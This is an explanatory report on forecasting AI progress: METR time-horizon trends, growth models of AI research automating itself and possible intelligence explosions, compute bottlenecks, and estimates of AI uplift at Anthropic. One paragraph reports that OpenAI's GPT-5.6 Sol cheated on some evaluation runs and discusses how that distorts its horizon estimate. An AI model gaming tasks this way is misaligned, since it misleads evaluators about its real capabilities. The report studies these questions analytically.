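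The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may not stay the same. METR considers the two trends very similar, but between OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 50% horizon tripled from 1 hour 32 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose only from 20 to 27 minutes. Some readers of *METR Time Horizons* saw a slowdown at 80%, while others suspected that noise had inflated the 50% values of the newest models, and there are too few models to settle the question.

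The reliability a user needs depends on the work. A programmer who can check a result in a minute may not mind discarding half of them. But retrying helps only when failures are random, and GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the tasks near its horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

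To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. The old suite had few tasks that the best models usually failed, and the human completion times for its longest tasks were often guesses. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that range spans 13 months of progress.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons changed more. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%.

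This makes sense because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor shifts the line without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, whose quick times would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

METR's estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours, when runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, to over 270 hours, when they counted as successes. The high figure is at least 24 times the low one, a difference of more than 16 months of progress at the faster rate. Neither extreme is obviously right, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task but may have been able to do it honestly.

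In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark has almost nothing to do with whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects to the small and, in his view, biased sample of human testers. He also objects that the tasks differ from ordinary work because they involve no other people, seldom require workers to economise and rarely involve a penalty for mistakes. METR had disclosed these differences itself. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the whole product than when an automatic check was used.

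ErnestScribbler's result partly addresses the complaint about the testers, because most errors in human times would affect the level of the trend more than its speed, but it doesn't address the complaint about the tasks. Witkin still goes too far in saying that the benchmark measures almost nothing of substance, since a model that can complete 12-hour programming tasks is clearly better at programming than one limited to four-minute tasks.

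METR has proposed a separate measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which AI and human workers achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Human contributors spent about \$2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, given up to \$10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between \$0 and \$3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. Easy gains were scarce because the models started from a record that people had already improved many times, but much of the research at a leading AI company presumably starts from a similar position.

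### Tasks that need judgement

The November update also covers work that a program can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

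In the same summary, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of useful designs, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful or the two statements cover different sets of designs. Models do seem to have improved at this task, but two ratings a year apart aren't enough to estimate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

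Choosing a research direction is like scoring a philosophical argument in that no quick test can show whether the judgment was right. A company may need months to find out whether a line of research was worth pursuing, so reinforcement learning gives a model far less practice at choosing research directions than at debugging.

Quick checks also help the model while it works. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post about software engineering (SWE), describes an agent that writes tests, changes the program, runs the tests and repeats, so a bad decision usually gets corrected before it does much harm. Without such tests, the agent has to recognise a bad decision by judgement, and the post describes AI judgement as poor in many fields and slow to improve.

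The author tried both kinds of work. On two large software projects that would take people 3 to 30 person-years, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was of low quality. On an AI research task to improve something already well optimised, they made a few days' to just over a week's progress. They were poor at finding ideas and deciding which ones deserved time. The author did not identify the projects, so nobody else can check these estimates, but they fit METR's findings.

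Redwood Research estimates that the 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, while the horizon on random internal tasks at AI companies is a third to a half as long. For Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite, this would imply six working weeks on the easily checked tasks and four to six hours on the internal ones. The estimate for internal tasks may be too high, since OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

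Whether this gap is growing matters more than its size. A constant threefold gap would delay each date in the extrapolation by less than six months at the faster rate, but a widening gap would mean that the horizon on real research doubles more slowly than the one on METR's chart. Redwood Research saw no rapid widening in early 2026, whereas Naam used company data to argue in November that real work was falling further behind the extrapolations every month.

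### Whether the curve should bend upward

Steady doubling appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Some forecasters expect the line to curve upward as AI agents get better at correcting their own mistakes. An agent that could notice and repair all its mistakes could finish a task of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. As agents approach that ability, each doubling should be easier than the last. Redwood Research thinks this has already begun for easily checked software tasks.

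Even a mild curve makes a large difference. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The seven doublings from 16 hours to a working year then take

$$3.6 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^7}{1 - 0.9} \approx 19\ \text{months}$$

instead of 25. All later doublings, however many, fit into the first 36 months, so the horizon would become infinite in March 2029. This doesn't mean that AI could do everything by then. It only means that length would no longer be what makes a task hard.

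AI could also make the trend steeper by speeding up its own development. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote in November that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. That argument depends on how much AI already contributes to AI research, which a chart of time horizons doesn't measure.

The evidence for a continuing upward bend is weak so far. METR found that an exponential fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. That test could not detect a bend that started later. A prediction for the end of 2025 is more informative. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a commenter called β-redex pointed out that the upward-curving line in *AI 2027* implied an 80% horizon of four hours by then, whereas GPT-5's was 25 minutes. The horizon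 of Claude Opus 4.5, from November, was 27 minutes, about a ninth of the predicted four hours.

There are also reasons to expect the trend to slow. *METR Time Horizons* expects the doubling time to return to seven months in 2026 or 2027 because of the limit on reinforcement learning spending, which Toby Ord also stresses. If the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months until January 2027 and then rose to seven, the horizon would reach a working year in mid-2029. The 3.6 months reported in the November update is evidence against a slowdown that had already begun, but not against one in 2027.

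The shift in doubling time from seven months to roughly four could be the start of an upward curve or a single change to a steeper line. In 2026 it was hard to tell which from the old suite, because the two differ most at task lengths that the suite measured unreliably.

### Which horizon would amount to an Automated Coder

To forecast the Automated Coder from an extrapolated horizon, forecasters must first decide how long a horizon that milestone requires. METR's testers start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. An engineer who knows the company's code may need far less time. To replace that engineer, a model probably needs a horizon on METR's suite that is longer than the time the engineer takes to do the work. Marcus adds that software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years.

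The required time horizon could also be shorter than a typical project. Harnesses already divide large jobs into smaller ones, and an AI company doesn't need a year-long horizon for work that it can split into week-long pieces. METR designed its tasks to be hard to split. How much of an engineer's job is also hard to split has to be measured, and may differ between a routine internal tool and a new training system.

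*METR Time Horizons* offers a guess that six-month horizons would let AI companies do research and development about twice as fast, which is far from enough to replace their engineers. Redwood Research doubts that extreme skill at easily checked tasks would be enough by itself, because expensive experiments, and the judgement needed to choose and interpret them, would soon hold companies back. The Redwood author's estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 rose only from about 15% to just under 30%.

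Because the horizon keeps doubling, very different requirements lead to fairly similar dates. At 50% success, a forecaster who thinks one working month is enough would expect an Automated Coder in March 2027 at the faster rate, and one who requires ten working years would expect it in April 2029. At the slower rate, the dates are March 2028 and March 2032. Someone who thinks no horizon on such tasks is enough, as Witkin's argument suggests, can't get a date from the chart.

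## How AI research done by AI could produce a rapid takeoff

The trends in computing power and task length come from a period when people did most AI research. If AI took over that research, both trends could steepen, because each improvement would help produce the next.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself intellectual work, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explosion may not follow if improvements become harder to find, or if the work has to wait for something that AI can't supply.

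This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors, which then speed up development further. In a research note, METR (2026) complains that some people apply the term to any feedback, while others reserve it for research that AI does entirely by itself. The process can run through an ordinary AI company, with its agents, staff, automated tests and data centres. It doesn't need a single program that rewrites its own code, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out.

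Suppose a company runs AI agents on a fixed number of chips, and the agents find a training method that reaches the same capability with half the computation. The company can then train a better model on the same chips. If the method also reduces the computation needed to run a model, the company can run more copies. The new agents then look for the next improvement. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* calls it a software-driven intelligence explosion when AI improves vastly within months or years, mainly because companies use their chips more efficiently. New data centres take years to build, but a company can adopt a better algorithm in its next training run.

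In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson turned the argument into one of the first formal models of takeoff. He and others have since adapted the equations that economists use to study how research produces growth.

### A growth equation

A simple version is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-b} L^a,$$

where $A$ is software efficiency and $L$ is research labour. The exponent $a$ determines how much extra researchers help. It is below 1 if they get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent $b$ determines how quickly improvements get harder to find. At $b = 0$, the same team would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year forever. At $b = 1$, it would add the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage.

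Progress slows if the number of human researchers is fixed and $b$ is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of this in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort.

Now let AI supply the labour, so that $L = A$. The equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1+a-b},$$

and each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{b-a}$ times as long as the last. If $a$ is larger than $b$, the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty and the doublings get shorter. If $b$ is larger, they get longer.

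A rapid case could have $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.5$ and a first doubling that takes eight months, roughly the historical pace. Each later doubling takes 81% as long as the one before. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take 37 months instead of the 80 they would take at a constant pace, and the eleventh takes one month. All the remaining doublings happen by month 43, when the equation gives infinite efficiency. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so the equation must fail before then, but that could happen after an enormous gain.

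Swapping the exponents, so that $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.8$, makes each doubling take 23% longer than the last. The first ten doublings take about 20 years, and the eleventh takes more than five years. Progress never stops, but the loop can't maintain the original pace by itself.

An initial burst of progress is possible even when the loop fades. If automation suddenly gave the company ten times as much research labour, progress in the second example would start about three times as fast ($10^{0.5}$). The first three doublings would take under ten months instead of 30. Observers might easily mistake that burst for the start of an explosion.

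### Which exponent is larger

The doublings get shorter if $a/b$ is above 1. Davidson asks, in plainer terms, how many times software doubles when the total research input doubles. If it doubles more than once, progress accelerates after automation.

Researchers can estimate the ratio from growth rates. If efficiency grows steadily while research input also grows steadily, the equation implies that

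$$\frac{a}{b} = \frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research input}}.$$

Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a ratio of about 1, right on the border. They also list estimates of efficiency growth from 2.5x to 10x a year, depending on the method and on what counts as an algorithmic improvement. With research input still tripling, that range gives ratios from 0.8 to 2.1. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from earlier evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The data don't support a much stronger conclusion.

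A ratio slightly above 1 would make progress accelerate, but not enough for a rapid takeoff. With $a = 0.55$ and $b = 0.5$, the ten doublings take 69 months, not much less than 80. A takeoff within a year or two requires either a ratio well above 1 or a much faster starting pace.

The estimate of 1 may also be too high for this purpose. Cunningham and colleagues count computing power for experiments as part of the research input, and that computing power grew along with the number of researchers. Automation would multiply the number of researchers without adding chips for experiments.

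### Experiments need computing power

A company usually has to train models with a new training method to find out whether it works. A million extra AI researchers might propose a million more experiments, but adding researchers would not add chips to run them on. Critics of the rapid-takeoff argument therefore expect researchers to spend more and more of their time waiting for chips.

A calculation that computer scientists call Amdahl's law shows how severe this could be. Suppose AI speeds up 90% of the research process by a factor $s$, while the other 10% still takes as long as before. The whole process speeds up by

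$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/s}.$$

The overall speed-up is 5.3 if $s$ is 10 and 9.2 if $s$ is 100. Even infinitely fast AI would give a speed-up of only 10, because the remaining tenth of the work would still take as long as before. This limit is the same whether that tenth consists of experiments, meetings or decisions that only people can make.

Amdahl's law assumes that researchers can't use more labour to save computing power. In practice they can to some extent, for instance by analysing old results more carefully before they run a new experiment. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the formula

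$$P = \left(w L^{\rho} + (1-w) K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $P$ is the pace of software progress, $L$ is labour, $K$ is computing power and $w$ is the weight on labour. All three quantities $P$, $L$ and $K$ equal 1 today. The more negative $\rho$ is, the harder it is to replace one input with the other.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through the case of $\rho = -0.2$. With equal weights and fixed computing power, unlimited labour raises the pace to at most $0.5^{-5} = 32$ times today's, which Forethought rounds to about 30. The limit is 2 at $\rho = -1$, and there is no limit at $\rho = 0$. A modest disagreement about $\rho$ can therefore lead some people to expect an explosion and others a small speed-up.

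Similar limits can arise inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the compute, reducing one's use to zero only doubles the system's efficiency. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, low-level code that already gets 50% of the maximum performance out of a chip can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so progress might come in spurts that end once the easy components have improved.

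Some algorithmic gains may also appear only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that efficiency has improved faster for the largest models than for small ones. If that pattern continues, an automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips could discover good methods but lack the computing power to benefit fully from them.

### Replies to the bottleneck argument

Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for experiments. If researchers can train the same test model with half the computation, they can run twice as many tests on the same chips. This argument holds as long as small experiments remain informative. Cunningham and colleagues think it is unclear whether experiments need more computing power as companies' final training runs grow.

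AI could also choose better experiments. A researcher who recognises a hopeless idea saves the computing time that a less able colleague would have used to test it. Extra copies of a mediocre AI researcher wouldn't provide this benefit, so the quality of AI researchers might matter more than their number.

The figure of 30 is also open to objection because it relies on equal weights, which imply that labour and computing power are about equally scarce today, and they may not be. With $\rho$ still at $-0.2$, the limit rises from 32 to about 410 if the weight on labour is 0.7, and falls to 6 if it is 0.3. If the world had today's chips but only one slow researcher, adding the rest of the profession would surely bring a gain of far more than a factor of 30. The limit therefore depends on how short of researchers companies are now, which can't be determined from the formula.

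Even if software progress could speed up by at most 30 times, that would allow a rapid takeoff. A company at that limit would make a year's worth of today's software progress in 12 days. Progress would stay close to its present pace only if the limit were much lower or if further improvements became steeply harder to find. Companies can also use revenue from better AI to buy more chips, although this takes longer than changing the software.

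The evidence on how well labour can replace computing power is poor. Cunningham and colleagues call one attempt to infer it from changes in relative prices inconclusive. They propose asking managers at AI companies how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. A better test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of each, but that would be expensive. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in *My AI Opinions* that nobody knows how progress changes when research talent far exceeds computing power. That seems right, because no company has been in this situation.

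Training time is a separate obstacle. A company must train a model before the model's improved abilities can help with research, and training from scratch takes months. In the rapid example above, the 21st doubling takes about four days, far less time than companies now need to train and test a model. Eth and Davidson argue that workarounds could still permit a runaway loop. Companies might, for example, update an existing model instead of starting again, or use efficiency gains to make each training run shorter.

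Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if the time needed to go once around the loop rapidly shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, growth can still be faster than exponential. If a company took three months over each generation, and successive generations multiplied efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16, efficiency would rise a thousandfold in a year but would not become infinite at any date. The theorem is therefore compatible with a takeoff that most people would call explosive.

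### Why doubling researchers' output doesn't double progress

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies what a worker or team produces. Progress acceleration is the factor by which overall AI capabilities improve faster than before. Progress acceleration is smaller than uplift because researchers also need chips for their experiments and part of AI progress comes from larger training runs.

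Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a formula for converting one into the other. It sets the pace of algorithmic progress proportional to labour$^{0.55}$ × compute$^{0.45}$. An uplift of 4x with unchanged computing power therefore speeds up algorithmic progress by $4^{0.55}$, or about 2.15x. The post attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the remaining third to larger training runs, so the overall acceleration is

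$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2.15 + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.75.$$

Doubling the overall pace would take an uplift of about 5.3x. The 1.7x acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred for Anthropic in November corresponds to an uplift of about 3.7x, which is why they called that acceleration a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7x more productive.

The exponents are guesses, and the post gives a range for them. Doubling progress takes an uplift of 3.7x if labour's exponent is 0.7, and 21x if it is 0.3. According to the post, the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8x. Anthropic wrote that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which a staff survey had put at 4x. The post expresses strong scepticism about Anthropic's estimate. On the post's central formula, a true uplift of 40x would make AI progress more than five times as fast, rather than twice as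 fast.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "productivity". Redwood Research separates several meanings, each of which could give a different number for the same company:

- **Serial labour acceleration** is how much faster every employee would have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it. This is the uplift in the formula above.
- **Parallel labour acceleration** is how many times more employees of the same quality the company would need instead. Ten times as many people are less useful than the same people working ten times as fast, because some steps have to wait for others.
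- **Current work acceleration** is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. It can overstate the benefit because people use AI for low-value jobs that they would otherwise have skipped.
- **The share of work done by AI** is harder still to convert. AI might write 90% of a company's code without making the company anywhere near ten times as productive.

If AI makes a company's researchers four times as productive, the formula implies that AI improves 1.75 times as fast, not four times. Even that assumes the fourfold figure refers to serial labour acceleration, and it may refer to something weaker.

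### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, the simulation that the AI Futures Project uses for its forecasts, divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, which ends with the Automated Coder, AI automates coding. The model adds up the coding work that people and AI can do at each level of capability, and combines it with computing power to estimate how quickly an AI company can run experiments.

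The second stage automates research taste, so that AI also chooses the experiments. Lifland's median estimate is that the best researchers' taste is four times as valuable as the median researcher's. If AI reached the top of the human range, a company could get far more progress from the same chips. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter issue about the November forecasts, Zvi noted that many people consider research taste the main limiting factor.

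The third stage is the intelligence explosion, if there is one. AI does the research and continues to improve beyond human ability. As in the simple equation, the outcome depends on whether the gains from better researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Depending on the parameters, the simulation can produce a takeoff that takes months, a slow climb or a burst of progress that fades.

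In August 2026, Lifland raised his estimate of the rate at which AI's research taste improves by about 10% because of an evaluation that P-Zero Research had not yet published. In the preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research tasks with checkable answers. This is limited evidence that taste will improve sooner, because AI generally does best on checkable tasks.

The same update made the simulated takeoffs somewhat slower, because the group began to include the time needed to train a new model with each set of improved algorithms. The simulation still leaves out AI's possible contribution to designing and making chips, so Lifland uses his judgement to shorten its takeoff times. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the update, also allowed for unforeseen delays by setting a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations. These adjustments are reasonable,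 but they make the published forecasts depend on the forecasters' opinions as well as on the simulation.

### The August 2026 uplift method

The model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. In August the forecasters added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift. They came to prefer the uplift method because they have a clearer idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than of its time horizon.

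A simplified version has only three parameters. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 makes sense because an uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help at all. If uplift is $U_0$ now and $U_{AC}$ at the Automated Coder, and uplift minus 1 doubles every $T$ months, the wait is

$$T \times \log_2\left(\frac{U_{AC} - 1}{U_0 - 1}\right).$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, an uplift of 20x at the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

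Changing one parameter at a time gives these results:

| Change | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
| Uplift now 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now 1.04x | 44 | spring 2030 |
| 32x at the Automated Coder | 25 | September 2028 |

The final uplift matters least. Kokotajlo chose 20x, although the full model's median was 32x, because AI might do some coding tasks less efficiently than people. Choosing between those two values changes the wait by less than four months. Present uplift matters much more when it is small. The 1.04x in the table, which is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, more than doubles the wait.

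The doubling time is harder to defend. It comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic employees, which suggested an uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4x with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Adjusting for Mythos being ahead of the usual trend gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

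The two survey figures aren't really comparable, because the first is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo expects employees to overestimate their uplift, but argues that this wouldn't distort the growth rate unless the bias had increased. Using different samples and different types of average could distort it even if the bias stayed constant.

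The simplified model also has no feedback loop, since it only continues a trend. In the full model, uplift minus 1 doubles faster as the Automated Coder approaches, because AI is doing more of the research by then. The forecasters found it encouraging that the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. But all three draw on the same recent period of fast progress, so a general slowdown would make them all wrong.

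### Whether the loop can already sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop's present strength in September 2026. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep getting faster without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. This happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

$$r \times u \times c > 1.$$

Here $r$ is the return to research, which corresponds to $a/b$ in the simple equation. The letter $u$ stands for the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and $c$ for how strongly better algorithms raise that index. They estimated $r$ at about 1 and $c$ at about 6.5, so the condition holds if

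$$u > \frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 0.15.$$

To reach the threshold, each extra ECI point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If uplift rose from 1x to 4x over those 16 points, each point raised it by about 9%. They concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

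Even 9% a point is probably too high. It comes from treating the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported as an increase in total research effort, but they reported only an increase in their own productivity. Converting the 4x with Redwood Research's exponent gives 2.15x over the same 16 points, or about 5% a point.

The 15% threshold is much less certain than the comparison with 9% suggests. If efficiency grows 10x a year instead of 3x, which is one of the paper's estimates, $r$ rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the loop would already pass at 9%. If research input has recently grown 6x a year instead of 3x, the threshold rises to 25%.

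The average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If uplift had reached 2x after the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of those four would have added 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to be increasing, so their result describes a past average better than the situation at the end of 2026. In METR's July note, two of them described the calibration as very loose and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

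A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. By the paper's figures, the loop's strength is about 0.6 (0.09 × 6.5). An initial gain of 1 leads to another 0.6, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5. While the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power keep growing, AI progress could therefore become much faster than without the loop. It would slow again if those outside inputs stopped growing, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration would continue.

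An acceleration could also remain narrow. The loop needs AI that is good at AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues think such AI might improve quickly at tasks with checkable results but only slowly at others. Software and mathematics could then advance very fast while work that depends on judgement or scarce data changed much less. A company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher well before it had AI that could do most other expert work. The narrow system might eventually find a way to learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings, which would extend the gains to other fields.

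## Measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research

Most of the evidence on how much AI already helps with AI research comes from Anthropic. The company has surveyed its staff, counted their code and rated how much of its research Claude leads, and in 2026 it let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. Surveys and code counts are evidence that AI makes staff more productive. The slope of capability scores over time is a more direct measure of whether progress has sped up, but it doesn't show why.

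### Staff surveys

Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4x with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. By October, users of the company's most capable internal model put their uplift at about 12x, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR treated the 12x figure as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that it came from informal Slack polls, which employees answered with little effort, and that one person's speed-up isn't the whole company's. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In one METR trial, developers thought AI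 had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

Outside estimates were much lower than the 4x figure. In August, the AI Futures Project cited a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who put the uplift to AI research labour as a whole at 1.7x. Redwood Research also considered it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every employee work four times as fast. By Redwood's formula, a 1.7x uplift makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, while a 4x uplift makes it 1.75 times as fast.

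### Code volume

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

Anthropic published other figures in June. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. The result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. That is a large gain on one program, but research overall would speed up by less because researchers don't spend all their time waiting for that program to run. All these figures are self-reported and unaudited, and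 Anthropic released them days after filing to go public.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. Suppose that before AI, researchers spent a share $\beta$ of their time coding, and that AI helps with nothing else. If code output rises by a factor $M$, a standard economic model gives an uplift of

$$U = M^{\beta}.$$

With half the time spent on coding, $U = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$.

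Kwa found that the model's answer barely depends on the trade-off it assumes between coding and other work. If the two are hard to substitute for each other, researchers shift their time to other work as coding gets faster. For them to still produce eight times as much code, AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, which gives an uplift of 2.75x. If the two are easy to substitute, researchers spend more time coding, so each hour needs to be only 4.8 times as productive, and the uplift is 2.9x.

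The share of time spent coding matters far more. Kwa used 50% because it was roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable. The formula gives 1.9x at 30% and 4.3x at 70%.

The new code may also be worth less than the old. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, his estimate fell to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI might use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by the central value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4x, and the uplift to about 2x. Researchers may also be writing code they don't need, partly because coding has become more fun.

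Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5x, though he notes that others at METR disagree. Under Redwood's formula, that uplift would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. His estimate is therefore consistent with Anthropic's April statement that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's progress.

### The share of research that Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work.

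If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The effect could be larger, because AI also assists with work that people lead. It could also be smaller if much of what Claude leads is work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

The share rose quickly, from 1% in February to 26% in August. Zvi quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The date at which an extrapolation reaches 90% depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the two points reaches it in late 2027, while an S-shaped curve reaches it in early 2027. The last 10% might also be much harder to automate than the first 90%.

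### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

Four METR researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a combined time equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews. On 5 November, METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report of roughly 100 pages that Anthropic redacted before publication.

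They saw data that outsiders almost never see. According to Zvi, it included test scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of past and present training methods, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and internal documents about research AI had done by itself. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases and kept some sensitive topics out of the interviews.

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few scores link the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI values can't be compared with values on Epoch AI's index.

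Researchers measure acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the later slope by the earlier one. For example, if scores rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. METR estimated a ratio of 1.9x for Anthropic, with a 95% interval from 1.5x to 2.8x, which means about two years of progress at the old pace in a single year.

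METR's overall judgement was slightly different. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3x or 3x. This range is wider than the statistical interval because it also allows for doubts about the method and the index, and the team still disagreed after seeing the private data.

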